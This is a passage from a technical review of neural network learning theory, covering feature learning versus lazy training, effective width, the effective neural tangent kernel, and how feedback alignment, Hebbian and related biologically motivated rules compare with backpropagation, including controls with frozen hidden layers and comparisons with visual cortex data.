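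The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will succeed. The Bayesian learner considers all possible weights in proportion to their probability, however long that would take. A function can therefore be learnable under the theorem even if no efficient algorithm can find a good network for it.

The theorem compares the functions that networks compute, not their hidden layers. Its proof builds a small network from the wide network's learned directions, so the small network can have a similar representation. But training a small network might produce a different representation.

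### When single units specialize

In a mean-field network, many units do the same job, so removing one hardly matters, whereas a narrow network may have only one unit for each job. Physicists call it specialization when individual hidden units come to represent different features. They usually study it by training one network to imitate another, so they can check whether each hidden unit has aligned with a particular unit of the target network.

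Specialization is a stronger condition than compression. Suppose the target sums the squares of its hidden units' inputs with equal readout weights. Rotating the set of hidden units leaves this function unchanged, so a network can't recover the original units from any amount of data. It can still learn which input directions matter and ignore the rest.

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data specialization requires. Their networks have an intermediate width, proportional to the number of inputs d. The number of training examples is proportional to d², about as many as there are weights. The learner has the same architecture as the target and makes the best possible use of the data.

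With one hidden layer and a typical nonlinearity, learning has two phases as the amount of data increases. At first, the learner captures the linear and quadratic parts of the target without identifying any of the target's units. Above a critical ratio of examples to d², the learner's units begin to align with individual target units, starting with those that have the largest readout weights. If all the readout weights are equal in size, the units align at the same time. In deeper networks, the early layers specialize with less data than the later ones.

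The gain over random features can be large. In one comparison, the target had 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. A frozen network with 33,750 random features and a well-tuned readout still had a higher error than the best possible network with 75 trained units. However, Barbier and colleagues found that lower error by starting their sampling algorithm close to the target's own weights, so the result shows what 75 units can achieve, but not whether training from a random start would reach it.

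Barbier and colleagues argue that, for many targets, the time needed to reach the specialized solution grows exponentially with the number of inputs. When the target's readout weights could take only a few distinct values, the algorithms they tested got stuck at solutions with no specialized units. A network can therefore fail to find the target's features even when it has enough units and data.

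### The best width for a given amount of data

In the previous calculation, features could become learnable one after another. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, turned this into a prediction of how many hidden units a given data set can support. The target again has one hidden layer, and its i-th unit has readout weight v_i. The best possible learner can detect that unit only if

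$$\frac pd\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}>\lambda_\varphi$$

where Δ is the variance of the noise in the labels, ε is the learner's own remaining error, and λ_φ is a constant that depends on the nonlinearity. The remaining error appears beside the noise because features that the learner has not yet identified look like noise to it. As p grows, units cross the threshold in order of importance, and the error drops a little at each crossing.

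Nguyen and Barbier call the number of detectable units the effective width. If the readout weights shrink as 1/i, the effective width grows as √(p/d), so quadrupling the data doubles the number of detectable units. The error falls as 1/√p until every unit is detectable, and then as 1/p.

They tested the prediction on networks trained with Adam to imitate a target network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. With 40,000 examples, a network with fewer than 100 hidden units had a lower test error than one with all 100. Across different amounts of data, test error fell as width increased up to a point, then rose. Networks near the effective width followed the predicted rates, except for roughly the weakest 5% of features, which Adam never learned. In wider networks, the extra units fit noise.

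This is a real advantage of narrow networks, but it comes from the training procedure. The best possible learner uses all 100 units, and the ones it cannot yet identify do not hurt its performance. The advantage does not contradict the width-robustness theorem, under which a learner that needs ten times as much data still counts as equally capable. The experiments tested no networks wider than the target, so they do not show how very wide networks with mean-field scaling would perform.

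The theory behind the effective width relies on assumptions from statistical physics that Nguyen and Barbier have not proved for these networks. It covers only some nonlinearities, including odd functions such as tanh, and the sudden jumps depend on that restriction. In a simpler model with a single feature, a ReLU unit has no threshold. Nguyen and Barbier started their sampling checks with the detectable units already at the target's weights, so the checks confirm the predicted errors but not the effective width.

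### When feature learning makes the test error worse

Compression clearly helps on data with irrelevant directions, but whether it helps on images depends on the architecture. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel as input, generally had lower test error in the lazy regime on images of digits, letters, clothes and everyday objects. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 did better with feature learning.

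One likely reason is that a fully connected layer can only learn to ignore fixed directions in the space of pixels. A few pixels near the edge of an image may never matter, but most irrelevant variation in a photograph doesn't lie along fixed directions. For example, a cat is still a cat if it moves slightly to the left or stretches a little, but the pixels that change depend on where the cat is. The small, shared filters in the convolutional layers are much better suited to such changes.

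Feature learning can also make a network less accurate. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022) attribute this to units gathering into a few groups, as they do in the stripe task. A function built from a few kinds of ReLU unit has a small number of sharp bends, which suits a target with a few important directions. If the target varies smoothly in all directions, the lazy network's average over thousands of random directions gives a smoother and more accurate fit. They showed this for random smooth functions on a sphere. On images, they found that fully connected networks with feature learning responded less smoothly to small deformations than lazy ones did, which plausibly explains the feature-learning networks' higher error.

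Test error is therefore a poor measure of whether a hidden layer has learned anything. A fully connected network whose hidden layer changes substantially in training can have a higher test error than one whose hidden layer stays almost random, so a learning rule may look better on an image benchmark because it changes the hidden layer less.

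## What do different learning rules do in a wide network?

In a wide lazy network, feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and the Hebbian rule all have the same effect as training only the readout. Their hidden-layer updates move the weights, but the effects on the output cancel. When the network learns features, the readout weights adapt to the feedback, so the hidden-layer updates start to help and the rules produce different representations.

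### The effective neural tangent kernel

The NTK predicts how a gradient step on one example changes the output at another input. Bordelon and Pehlevan extend it to rules that do not follow the gradient. In a network with L hidden layers, each layer of weights contributes a product of two numbers:

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Phi_\ell(x,x')\,M_{\ell+1}(x,x')$$

Φ_ℓ is the similarity between the two inputs' activity in layer ℓ, where layer 0 is the input. M_{ℓ+1} is the gradient match in the next layer up. It is the average, over that layer's units, of the unit's true gradient signal at x times the learning rule's signal at x′, with both signals first divided by the output error. For the readout, M is 1 because every rule here trains the readout by its true gradient.

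With α = 1, a small step on x′ with error e changes the output at x by ηeK(x, x′), as before. Under backpropagation, the rule's signal is the true gradient signal, so K is the ordinary NTK. Under other rules, K is called the effective NTK. It can be negative even when x and x′ are the same input, in which case the step increases the error on that input. It can also be asymmetric, so training on A can affect B more than training on B affects A.

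For the four-unit network and the input A = (1, 1), with an error of 1 and the feedback weights used earlier, the numbers are:

| Rule | Readout part | Gradient match | Hidden part | Effective NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Error-modulated Hebbian rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The hidden part is the gradient match multiplied by the inner product of A with itself, which is 2. With η = 0.2, the effective NTK predicts that feedback alignment will raise the output by 0.2, close to the actual rise of 0.22.

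### Lazy networks under each rule

The Hebbian rule did well in this example by luck. Its signal is the unit's own activity, which is unrelated to the sign of the unit's readout weight. With four units, the products of activity and readout weight happened to add up to a positive number, but with thousands of units, the positive and negative products nearly cancel.

Under backpropagation, the match between feedback and readout weights is an average of squared readout weights, which is about 0.5 for ReLU units because half of them are active. Feedback alignment replaces the readout weights a_i with random weights b_i in the feedback, so the match is an average of products a_i b_i with random signs. Its typical size shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of hidden units, and is about 0.007 for 10,000 units. The hidden weights move about as far as they do under backpropagation, but half of the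 units push the output the wrong way, so their effects mostly cancel.

In the lazy regime, training cannot fix this, because neither the readout weights nor the hidden activity changes enough to create a match. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the effective NTK of all three rules therefore stays equal to its readout part in the infinite-width limit. In this limit, they expect the rules to get the same test scores as those published for infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which use the same kernel. They expect backpropagation to get the scores published for the full NTK.

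Real networks have finite width, so a small random match remains. The squared relative error of the infinite-width kernel shrinks like 1/N, where N is the width, and is larger for deep networks with random feedback.

### Feedback that resembles the forward weights

Feedback weights do not have to be completely random. Bordelon and Pehlevan also study a version of feedback alignment that builds each feedback matrix from the starting forward weights W(0) and a fresh random matrix R:

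$$B=\big(\rho\,W(0)+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,R\big)^{\top}$$

ρ is the correlation between the feedback weights and the initial forward weights. When ρ = 0, the rule is ordinary feedback alignment, and when ρ = 1, the feedback weights are a fixed copy of the initial forward weights. Any ρ above 0 requires some weight transport at the start of training, but none afterward.

The error signal passes through one such matrix for each layer it travels back, and every matrix multiplies the match by ρ. In a lazy network with three hidden layers, the four layers of weights therefore contribute to the kernel in these proportions, relative to backpropagation:

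| Rule | Readout | Third hidden layer | Second hidden layer | First hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, or feedback with ρ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback with ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Feedback with ρ = 0, direct feedback, Hebbian rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an infinitely wide ReLU network trained and tested on the same input, every layer contributes equally to learning under backpropagation. The layers' total contribution is proportional to 4 under backpropagation, 1.875 with ρ = 0.5, and 1 with ρ = 0 (ordinary feedback alignment), so at the same step size backpropagation initially learns four times as fast as ordinary feedback alignment. The readout accounts for a quarter of the learning under backpropagation, a little over half with ρ = 0.5, and all of it with ρ = 0.

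The choice of ρ also affects what the network predicts for new inputs. A larger ρ gives the kernel a sharper peak, so each training example has relatively more influence on inputs very close to it.

### How feature learning creates a match

The four-unit network shows how random feedback can become useful. In the first step of feedback alignment, the activities of the three active units change by +0.2, +0.2 and −0.2, following the signs of their feedback weights. In the second step, the readout update is proportional to the new activities, so with an error of 0.78, those changes add about +0.016, +0.016 and −0.016 to the readout weights.

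The hidden-layer update at one step shifts the hidden activity in the direction of the feedback weights, and the readout update at the next step adds a multiple of this shift to the readout weights. This extra change is proportional to the product of the errors at the two steps, so it moves the readout weights toward the feedback weights when both errors have the same sign.

In a wide network with α = 1, each activity changes by order 1/√N, and the trace in each readout weight is only of order 1/N. Width by itself doesn't prevent alignment, though, because the activities, the readout weights and the match all change by order 1 if the richness γ₀ stays fixed as the network widens.

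Bordelon and Pehlevan describe this regime with equations for the layers' similarities and gradient matches, which change during training but become predictable at infinite width. They compared the equations with networks that had three hidden layers of 4,000 tanh units each and were trained by direct feedback alignment. Networks with a larger γ₀ trained faster and ended with better gradient alignment. At large γ₀, the last hidden layer's similarity table came to depend almost entirely on the labels. The theory predicted these changes well, and more accurately for networks with a larger γ₀.

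### A model with an exact solution

For one simple network, we can calculate exactly how the rules differ. It has a single, infinitely wide layer of linear hidden units, and its training inputs are perpendicular to one another and equally long. Bordelon and Pehlevan keep track of three quantities:

- H is the task component of the hidden layer's similarity table. It is large if examples with similar targets have similar activity. It starts at 1.
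- M is the gradient match, which starts at ρ for feedback alignment and at 1 for backpropagation.
- q measures how far the hidden layer has moved along the feedback weights. It starts at 0.

Let y be the length of the list of targets and e the remaining error along that list. For feedback alignment, the equations are

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\gamma_0 e,\qquad \frac{dH}{dt}=2\gamma_0 q\,e,\qquad \frac{dM}{dt}=\gamma_0 q\,e,\qquad \frac{de}{dt}=-(H+M)\,e$$

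The last equation contains the two parts of the effective NTK, with H for the readout and M for the hidden layer. The first three imply that H = 1 + q² and M = ρ + q²/2 throughout training. Substituting these into the last equation shows that the error reaches zero when

$$\tfrac12 q^3+(1+\rho)\,q=\gamma_0 y$$

For backpropagation, the final values are H = M = √(1 + γ₀²y²).

When γ₀y = 2 and ρ = 0, the solution is q ≈ 1.18, which gives H ≈ 2.39 and M ≈ 0.70. When ρ = 1, the solution is q ≈ 0.85, which gives H ≈ 1.72 and M ≈ 1.36. Backpropagation ends with H ≈ 2.24. Of the three, feedback that starts out unrelated to the readout weights produces the most task structure in the hidden layer, even though its final gradient match is the worst.

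This happens because q grows in proportion to the error accumulated over training. With ρ = 0, the hidden updates contribute nothing to the output at first, so the error lasts longer and keeps changing the hidden layer. With ρ = 1, the hidden updates help reduce the error immediately, so it disappears before the hidden layer has changed as much.

M can exceed 1 because it depends on the size of the signals as well as their direction. Dividing by their sizes gives the gradient alignment, which is a cosine. The alignment rises from 0 to 0.41 with ρ = 0, but falls from 1 to 0.85 with ρ = 1 because the readout weights change while the feedback stays fixed. M and the alignment can therefore move in opposite directions during the same run.

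The ranking of the rules depends on the richness. The formulas give these final values:

| γ₀y | H, backpropagation | H, feedback with ρ = 0 | H, feedback with ρ = 1 | Gradient alignment, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.002 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 1.72 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 34 | 33 | 0.94 |

Backpropagation gives a larger H than feedback alignment with ρ = 0 once γ₀y exceeds 2√2 (about 2.83), where both give H = 3. For large γ₀y, H grows in proportion to γ₀y under backpropagation but only as (2γ₀y)^(2/3) under feedback alignment. Under backpropagation, the hidden updates get stronger as the readout weights grow, so both layers grow together. Under feedback alignment, the feedback weights stay the same size. The hidden responses grow like q and the readout weights like q²/2, so the readout weights contribute more to the growth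 of the output.

Good gradient alignment at the end of training therefore doesn't imply a representation like backpropagation's. At γ₀y = 100, the alignment is 0.94, but H is only a third as large as with backpropagation.

Other networks showed some of the same effects. In linear networks with three hidden layers, a larger ρ gave faster training and a better gradient match, but less task structure in the hidden layers. In a ReLU network with 2,000 hidden units and γ₀ = 2, trained on ten random inputs, feedback alignment's kernel was less related to the targets than backpropagation's at the start of training, but more related to them at the end. Bordelon and Pehlevan did not test how well the rules generalize at different values of γ₀, so their results do not show that a larger H means a lower test error.

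### Why the Hebbian rule doesn't align with the task

The Hebbian rule also changes the hidden layer when γ₀ is large, but the change has little to do with the task. In the linear model, it follows these equations for each example μ:

$$\frac{dH_{\mu\mu}}{dt}=2\gamma_0 e_\mu^2H_{\mu\mu},\qquad \frac{de_\mu}{dt}=-\big[H_{\mu\mu}+\gamma_0e_\mu(y_\mu-e_\mu)\big]e_\mu$$

H_μμ is the similarity of an example's hidden activity to itself, and neither equation involves any other example. The rule strengthens whatever activity pattern an example already produces. Because the error is squared, the direction of the change doesn't depend on the label, so the rule can't make the hidden activity of two examples more alike because they share a label.

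For example, suppose there are four training examples with targets 1, 1, −1 and −1, and γ₀ = 1. The list of targets has length 2, so γ₀y = 2 again. Solving the equations gives these similarities after training:

| Rule | An example with itself | Two examples with the same target | Two examples with opposite targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backpropagation | 1.31 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
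| Feedback alignment, ρ = 0 | 1.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Error-modulated Hebbian rule | 1.90 | 0 | 0 |

The Hebbian rule makes each example's activity larger than the other rules do. The readout still fits the targets, but the rule doesn't group the examples by target. Measuring only how much a representation changes would therefore make the Hebbian rule look like a strong feature learner.

Real inputs are not perpendicular, so the Hebbian rule can affect several examples at once, but it then follows the statistics of the inputs rather than the labels. Using the error instead of its square would not solve the problem. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that a linear network could then learn only positive targets. Without an error term, the weights would never stop changing.

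### Does feedback alignment align in a wide network?

Lillicrap and colleagues named feedback alignment after their observation that the forward weights come to match the feedback weights. In *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights*, Song, Xu and Lafferty (2021) proved that a wide enough two-layer network can fit its training data without this happening, and suggested that the method's name may be a bit of a misnomer.

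For squared error, the α = 1 scaling and n training examples, they prove that the error falls to zero exponentially fast while the cosine between the readout and feedback weights stays at most of order n/√N. The hidden part of the effective NTK could make the error grow, but in a wide network it stays too small to outweigh the readout part. Learning therefore happens in the readout, which agrees with Bordelon and Pehlevan's lazy limit.

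The theorem assumes a smooth, bounded nonlinearity and a width of at least order n⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of examples. For 50 examples, n⁴ is about 6 million. But in simulations with 50 examples, alignment in networks of linear, ReLU and tanh units faded as the width grew from only 200 to 12,800.

Song and colleagues restored the alignment by adding a penalty on the size of the readout weights. In a linear network, the readout weights after t steps are a sum of three parts:

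$$a(t)=(\text{shrinking factor})\cdot a(0)+(\text{part from the starting hidden weights})+(\text{positive number})\cdot b$$

The last part comes from the feedback weights b. Without a penalty, the starting weights a(0) don't shrink, and in a wide network they are so much larger than the other two parts that the cosine with b stays near zero. The penalty shrinks a(0) until the parts built up during training are no longer negligible. Song and colleagues proved that, if the inputs are close to perpendicular and equally long, the cosine then stays above a positive constant that doesn't depend on the width. The penalty can stop after a while without destroying the alignment.

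In their simulations, a constant penalty also produced alignment in nonlinear networks, but it slowed training and left some training error. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped in narrower networks but not in very wide ones. On MNIST, with 1,000 hidden units, the penalty improved alignment considerably but test accuracy only slightly, so a large difference in alignment may have little effect on test accuracy.

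### Alignment first, fitting later

A large random starting readout is therefore an obstacle to alignment. *Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2021) studies networks without this obstacle, in which all the weights start close to zero. Its theory covers networks with a few hidden units and very many inputs, and assumes fresh data at every step. The task is to imitate a target network that also has a few hidden units.

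Training by direct feedback alignment had two phases. In the first, the readout weights grew along the feedback weights until the two were almost perfectly aligned. The hidden layer then received the true gradient direction, but the error plateaued because the readout was only a scaled copy of the random feedback weights. In the second phase, the readout moved away from the feedback weights toward values that fit the target, and alignment fell.

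Flipping the signs of a sigmoidal unit's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. Several solutions therefore fit the target equally well, and the network can fit it while keeping some alignment. Backpropagation could reach any of these solutions, depending on the starting weights, whereas direct feedback alignment always reached the one closest to its feedback weights. ReLU units don't have this symmetry, so a narrow ReLU layer can fail.

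Refinetti and colleagues found a similar effect in deeper networks with 100 units per layer, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started pairs of networks from different random weights and compared the weights after training. The cosine between the two networks' weights was at most 0.01 under backpropagation, but between 0.5 and 1 under direct feedback alignment when both networks used the same feedback weights. In a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels shuffled, the lower layers aligned first, then lost some of their alignment as the network fit the data. The gradient alignment still kept rising in every layer because the last layer stayed aligned.

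Alignment also depends on the data and the architecture. In networks with several outputs, correlated errors or errors of very different sizes weaken it. Convolutional layers reuse the same few weights across the image and set most other connections to zero, and weights constrained in this way generally can't match random feedback. According to Refinetti and colleagues, this may explain why direct feedback alignment trains convolutional networks so badly.

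They also warn that high alignment at the end of training does not guarantee the same results as backpropagation, because the early updates may have moved the network in a wrong direction. A rule with poor alignment might still find a good solution by a different route.

*Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (2025) tested another idealization in these models, the use of separate phases for responding and learning. It found that feedback-alignment rules can also learn in continuous time, without those phases.

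### Rules that match backpropagation in lazy networks

Random feedback loses the hidden layers' contribution in the lazy regime, but Boopathy and Fiete (2021), in *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop*, designed rules that keep it without copying weights at every step. The weights of a wide lazy network hardly change, so the signals that backpropagation uses to assign credit to its hidden units hardly change either. A rule can therefore compute those signals once, from the starting weights, and multiply them by the current output error throughout training.

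Their Align-ada rule combines this fixed feedback with each layer's current activity, while Align-zero combines it with each layer's activity at the start of training. They proved that, for squared error and a fixed training time, networks trained by either rule produce outputs that differ from those of a backpropagation-trained network by only order 1/√N, where N is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that Align-ada corresponds to feedback alignment with ρ = 1 in this regime.

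Boopathy and Fiete tested the rules on convolutional networks of different widths, using CIFAR-10 and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. In wide networks, Align-ada came close to backpropagation and did at least as well as feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and training only the readout. Align-zero did worse but improved with width. This suggests that the hidden activity changed more than the feedback signals did. When they raised the step size, the gap between their rules and backpropagation grew, and faster in narrow networks.

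On ImageNet, the training loss of both rules stayed close to backpropagation's for about 150,000 steps, while feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment did much worse. The result fits the lazy theory, in which random feedback trains only the readout. But these were convolutional networks, so the structural problem that Refinetti and colleagues describe could also have contributed.

The match shows that, in a sufficiently wide lazy network, a rule can get the full benefit of hidden-layer training without updating its feedback weights. This is stronger than matching a readout trained on random features, because the hidden weights contribute through their tangent features. The rules still need the initial forward weights to set up the feedback weights. Boopathy and Fiete acknowledge that this may be difficult for a brain, but consider it much easier than keeping the two sets of weights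 synchronized throughout training.

The match doesn't show that the rules can learn features. In the infinite-width limit, backpropagation leaves the representation unchanged, so a rule can match it perfectly without learning features. The accuracies were lower than those of normally trained networks and similar to those of other lazy networks. Boopathy and Fiete took this as confirmation that their wide networks were in the lazy regime, and left limits that allow feature learning to future work.

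They justify studying the lazy regime partly by noting that the brain's circuits seem to be much wider than artificial networks. But width alone doesn't make a network lazy. Rules that agree in the lazy limit can also differ greatly outside it, as backpropagation and feedback with ρ = 1 do in the exactly solvable model.

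## How much of a learning rule's test score can an untrained hidden layer explain?

In a wide lazy network, feedback alignment has the same effect as training only the readout, so its hidden-layer updates add nothing to its test score. Most networks in published tests are not that wide or lazy, and the readout's contribution to their scores can be measured only by experiment. On handwritten digits, the readout can account for nearly all of the score.

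### One hidden layer with fixed or trained weights

Illing and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 5,000 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied how the hidden weights were set. Some networks had fixed random weights. Others had fixed Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular direction and width, both chosen at random. A third group learned hidden weights from the images without labels, through principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) or sparse coding, which looks for a set of patterns so that any image can be rebuilt from just a few of them. The rest learned hidden weights with labels, through backpropagation or feedback alignment.

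These are the test accuracies with 5,000 hidden units that each saw a patch of 10 by 10 pixels:

| Hidden layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None, readout directly on the pixels | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| PCA | 98.2% | 50.8% |
| Sparse coding | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Fixed random weights | 98.4% | 52.0% |
| ICA | 98.8% | 53.9% |
| Fixed random Gabor filters | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 58.3% |

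The network with fixed random weights is a frozen-hidden control for the one trained by backpropagation, because the starting weights of both were drawn in the same way. On MNIST, a hidden layer trained by backpropagation adds 6.9 points to the score of a readout on the pixels, and the frozen random layer adds 6.5. On CIFAR-10, the gains are 17.2 and 10.9 points. A learning rule that matches backpropagation in this network would therefore beat the control by only 0.4 points on MNIST, or 40 test images, but by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10.

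The Gabor filters did even better, but they are not a control for backpropagation in the same sense. They build in prior knowledge that edges matter in images. Illing and colleagues also tuned the ranges of the filters' settings for accuracy on the training set, so the labels had some influence on the hidden layer even though no learning rule adjusted its individual weights. On MNIST, the filters beat backpropagation by 0.1 points, which is no larger than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, they fell 2.7 points short of backpropagation with the same patches, but they matched a fully connected network trained by backpropagation, which reached about 56%. Choosing good connections and filters therefore raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 about as much as training the hidden layer did.

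MNIST images vary mostly along a few directions, which also helps random features. Illing and colleagues found that about 20 directions account for 90% of the variance. A network trained by backpropagation on only the first 25 principal components had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 1.5% on the full images.

### The evidence from fully connected networks

Without the patches, fixed random weights scored lower than backpropagation at every width, most clearly in small layers. In layers with fewer units than the images' 784 pixels, they also scored lower than PCA, ICA and sparse coding. They beat sparse coding, which reached about 96%, only in large layers.

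Feedback alignment matched backpropagation in these fully connected networks, so it beat the frozen control. This is good evidence that its hidden-layer updates helped. The representation probably changed too, since random feedback gains almost nothing from tangent features in a wide lazy network. Illing and colleagues started the weights at about a tenth of the usual size, which favors feature learning, so the result doesn't conflict with the theory of the lazy limit.

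With the patches, feedback alignment scored 98.7% on MNIST, only 0.3 points above the control. The rule was the same, but the random layer was now so good that training could improve little on it.

Illing and colleagues also listed published MNIST scores for biologically plausible rules. Their network with frozen random patches scored higher than many of these rules, including Nøkland's direct feedback alignment (98.3%) and predictive coding (98%), a method in which each layer learns from errors in predicting the activity of its neighbors. However, many of the networks trained with these rules had no patches, so their proper control is a fully connected random layer, which scores lower. Some of the rules may well have trained their hidden layers usefully, but one can't tell from a score of 98% without the matching control.

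### Convolutional filters that hardly learn

Convolutional networks use small filters that slide across the image, so they have the advantage of patches built in. Launay, Poli and Krzakala (2019), in *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, trained one with three convolutional layers and a one-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. It reached 62.65% test accuracy, although the gradient alignment was only 0.02 in the first layer, 0.15 in the second and 0.59 in the third. Their best fully connected network, with three layers of 800 units, reached only 52.9%, even though its first layer had a much better learning signal, with an alignment of 0.84.

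A small step at an alignment of 0.02 lowers the loss only about 2% as much as an equally long step along the gradient, so the first layer's updates contributed very little and its filters acted much like random ones. Random filters are still useful. Each responds more strongly to some local patterns than to others, and sliding it across the image maps where those patterns occur. The nonlinearity turns these maps into features that a readout on the pixels could not compute, and the classifier learns which features go with which class.

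Launay and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy to the classifier. This is plausible, but the third convolutional layer's alignment of 0.59 suggests that it learned something too. Their version with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of images, is a cleaner example. Alignment was about zero in all three convolutional layers, yet the network still reached 48.5% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Launay and colleagues did not run the network with frozen filters, so they did not measure exactly how much the classifier contributed.

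Random filters no longer made up for the missing learning in a much deeper network. With direct feedback alignment, the 16-layer network VGG-16 scored 1% on CIFAR-100, the same as guessing among its 100 classes, while backpropagation reached 60%. On ImageNet, direct feedback alignment scored 0.7% and backpropagation 75.2%, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. Pictures of what the filters responded to showed recognizable patterns after backpropagation but only noise after direct feedback alignment. Like Refinetti and colleagues, Launay and colleagues attribute this failure to the constraints on convolutional weights, and they suspect that narrow layers fail to align for the same reason.

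The frozen control also helps explain bad scores like this one. If VGG-16 with frozen filters and a trained classifier scored well above 1% on CIFAR-100, the hidden-layer updates would have done harm. If it also scored 1%, the updates might only have failed to help.

### How far feedback-based rules have scaled

Later work produced better results, mostly by choosing different tasks and by making the feedback less random. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to recommending products, learning from graph-like data and generating new views of a scene. The rule came close to well-tuned backpropagation on these tasks, but the gap was larger for transformers.

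*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that plain feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. Rules whose feedback weights come to resemble the forward weights do far better. Weight Mirror and Kolen–Pollack learning adjust the feedback weights during training, and Product Feedback Alignment performs nearly as well as backpropagation without making the two sets of weights explicitly symmetric. Sign symmetry is simpler and gives each feedback weight the sign of the corresponding forward weight. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) cites evidence that it also approaches backpropagation on ImageNet, although it still requires a way to copy the signs from the forward weights to the feedback weights.

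Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, kept the feedback random and fixed and asked why alignment stops improving in deep convolutional networks. In a network with four convolutional layers, they measured how many effective dimensions the gradients covered during training, out of a maximum of 100. Backpropagation came close to 100, while feedback alignment ended at 12. Feedback alignment's updates kept pushing the weights in similar directions, which limited how well the lower layers could align.

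Boeshertz and colleagues tried two remedies, batch normalization and Muon, an optimizer that gives equal weight to all the directions in an update. Muon alone raised the four-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.5% to 69.5% and also improved its gradient alignment, so the hidden layers were getting a better signal. When they instead restricted the updates to two or five directions, feedback alignment failed badly, while backpropagation's performance barely dropped.

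The table compares these results, with backpropagation in the same network and setting:

| Rule | Network and data | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 71.9% |
| Feedback alignment with both remedies | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 75.2% |
| Feedback alignment with both remedies | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 24.3% | 46.2% |
| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 77.1% |
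| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product Feedback Alignment, better version | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.3% | 69.7% |

A readout on random filters is very unlikely to reach 76% on ImageNet, so the rules that do so almost certainly train their hidden layers. The 46.1% on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret because, although it is far above the failed baseline of 1.4%, that baseline is not a control with frozen hidden layers. The better alignment in the smaller network is stronger evidence that the remedies improved hidden-layer learning.

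### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Researchers who compare learning rules with the brain face a similar problem, because an untrained network may already partly resemble the brain. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained a small convolutional network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with four rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which changes a connection according to which of its two neurons fires first.

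The brain data came from three people who viewed 720 photographs in an MRI scanner. For each pair of photographs, Leutenegger calculated how different the network's responses were and how different the responses were in a brain area. The match is the rank correlation between these two tables of differences. For V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, the results were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Match with V1 |
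|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 |

The untrained network's accuracy is at chance because its readout was also untrained, so it is a control for the match with V1 but not for accuracy. Accuracy needs a separate control because STDP and predictive coding trained only the convolutional layers of their networks, while backpropagation trained the two layers above. In a correction to a companion study, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning Rules* (2026), Leutenegger reported that predictive coding had changed the first convolutional layer's weights by only about 2% and had never updated the third layer. The predictive coding network therefore reached 56.7% accuracy with filters that had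 barely changed. STDP's 57.4% is hardly better, so it is weak evidence that STDP learned useful filters.

The same correction withdrew the companion study's main finding, that predictive coding and STDP preserve the match with V1 better than backpropagation does. An error in how the software handled batch normalization had caused the difference. After the fix, predictive coding reduced the match more than backpropagation did.

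The untrained network's lead also depended on image size. Training used images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used images 224 pixels wide. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger varied the size and found no lead at 32 pixels, where the untrained network scored 0.045 and backpropagation 0.046. The lead grew steadily to 0.030 at 224 pixels. It was just as large when Leutenegger shrank the photographs to 32 pixels and then enlarged them again, so the extra detail in large images did not cause it. Each photograph's average brightness alone matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

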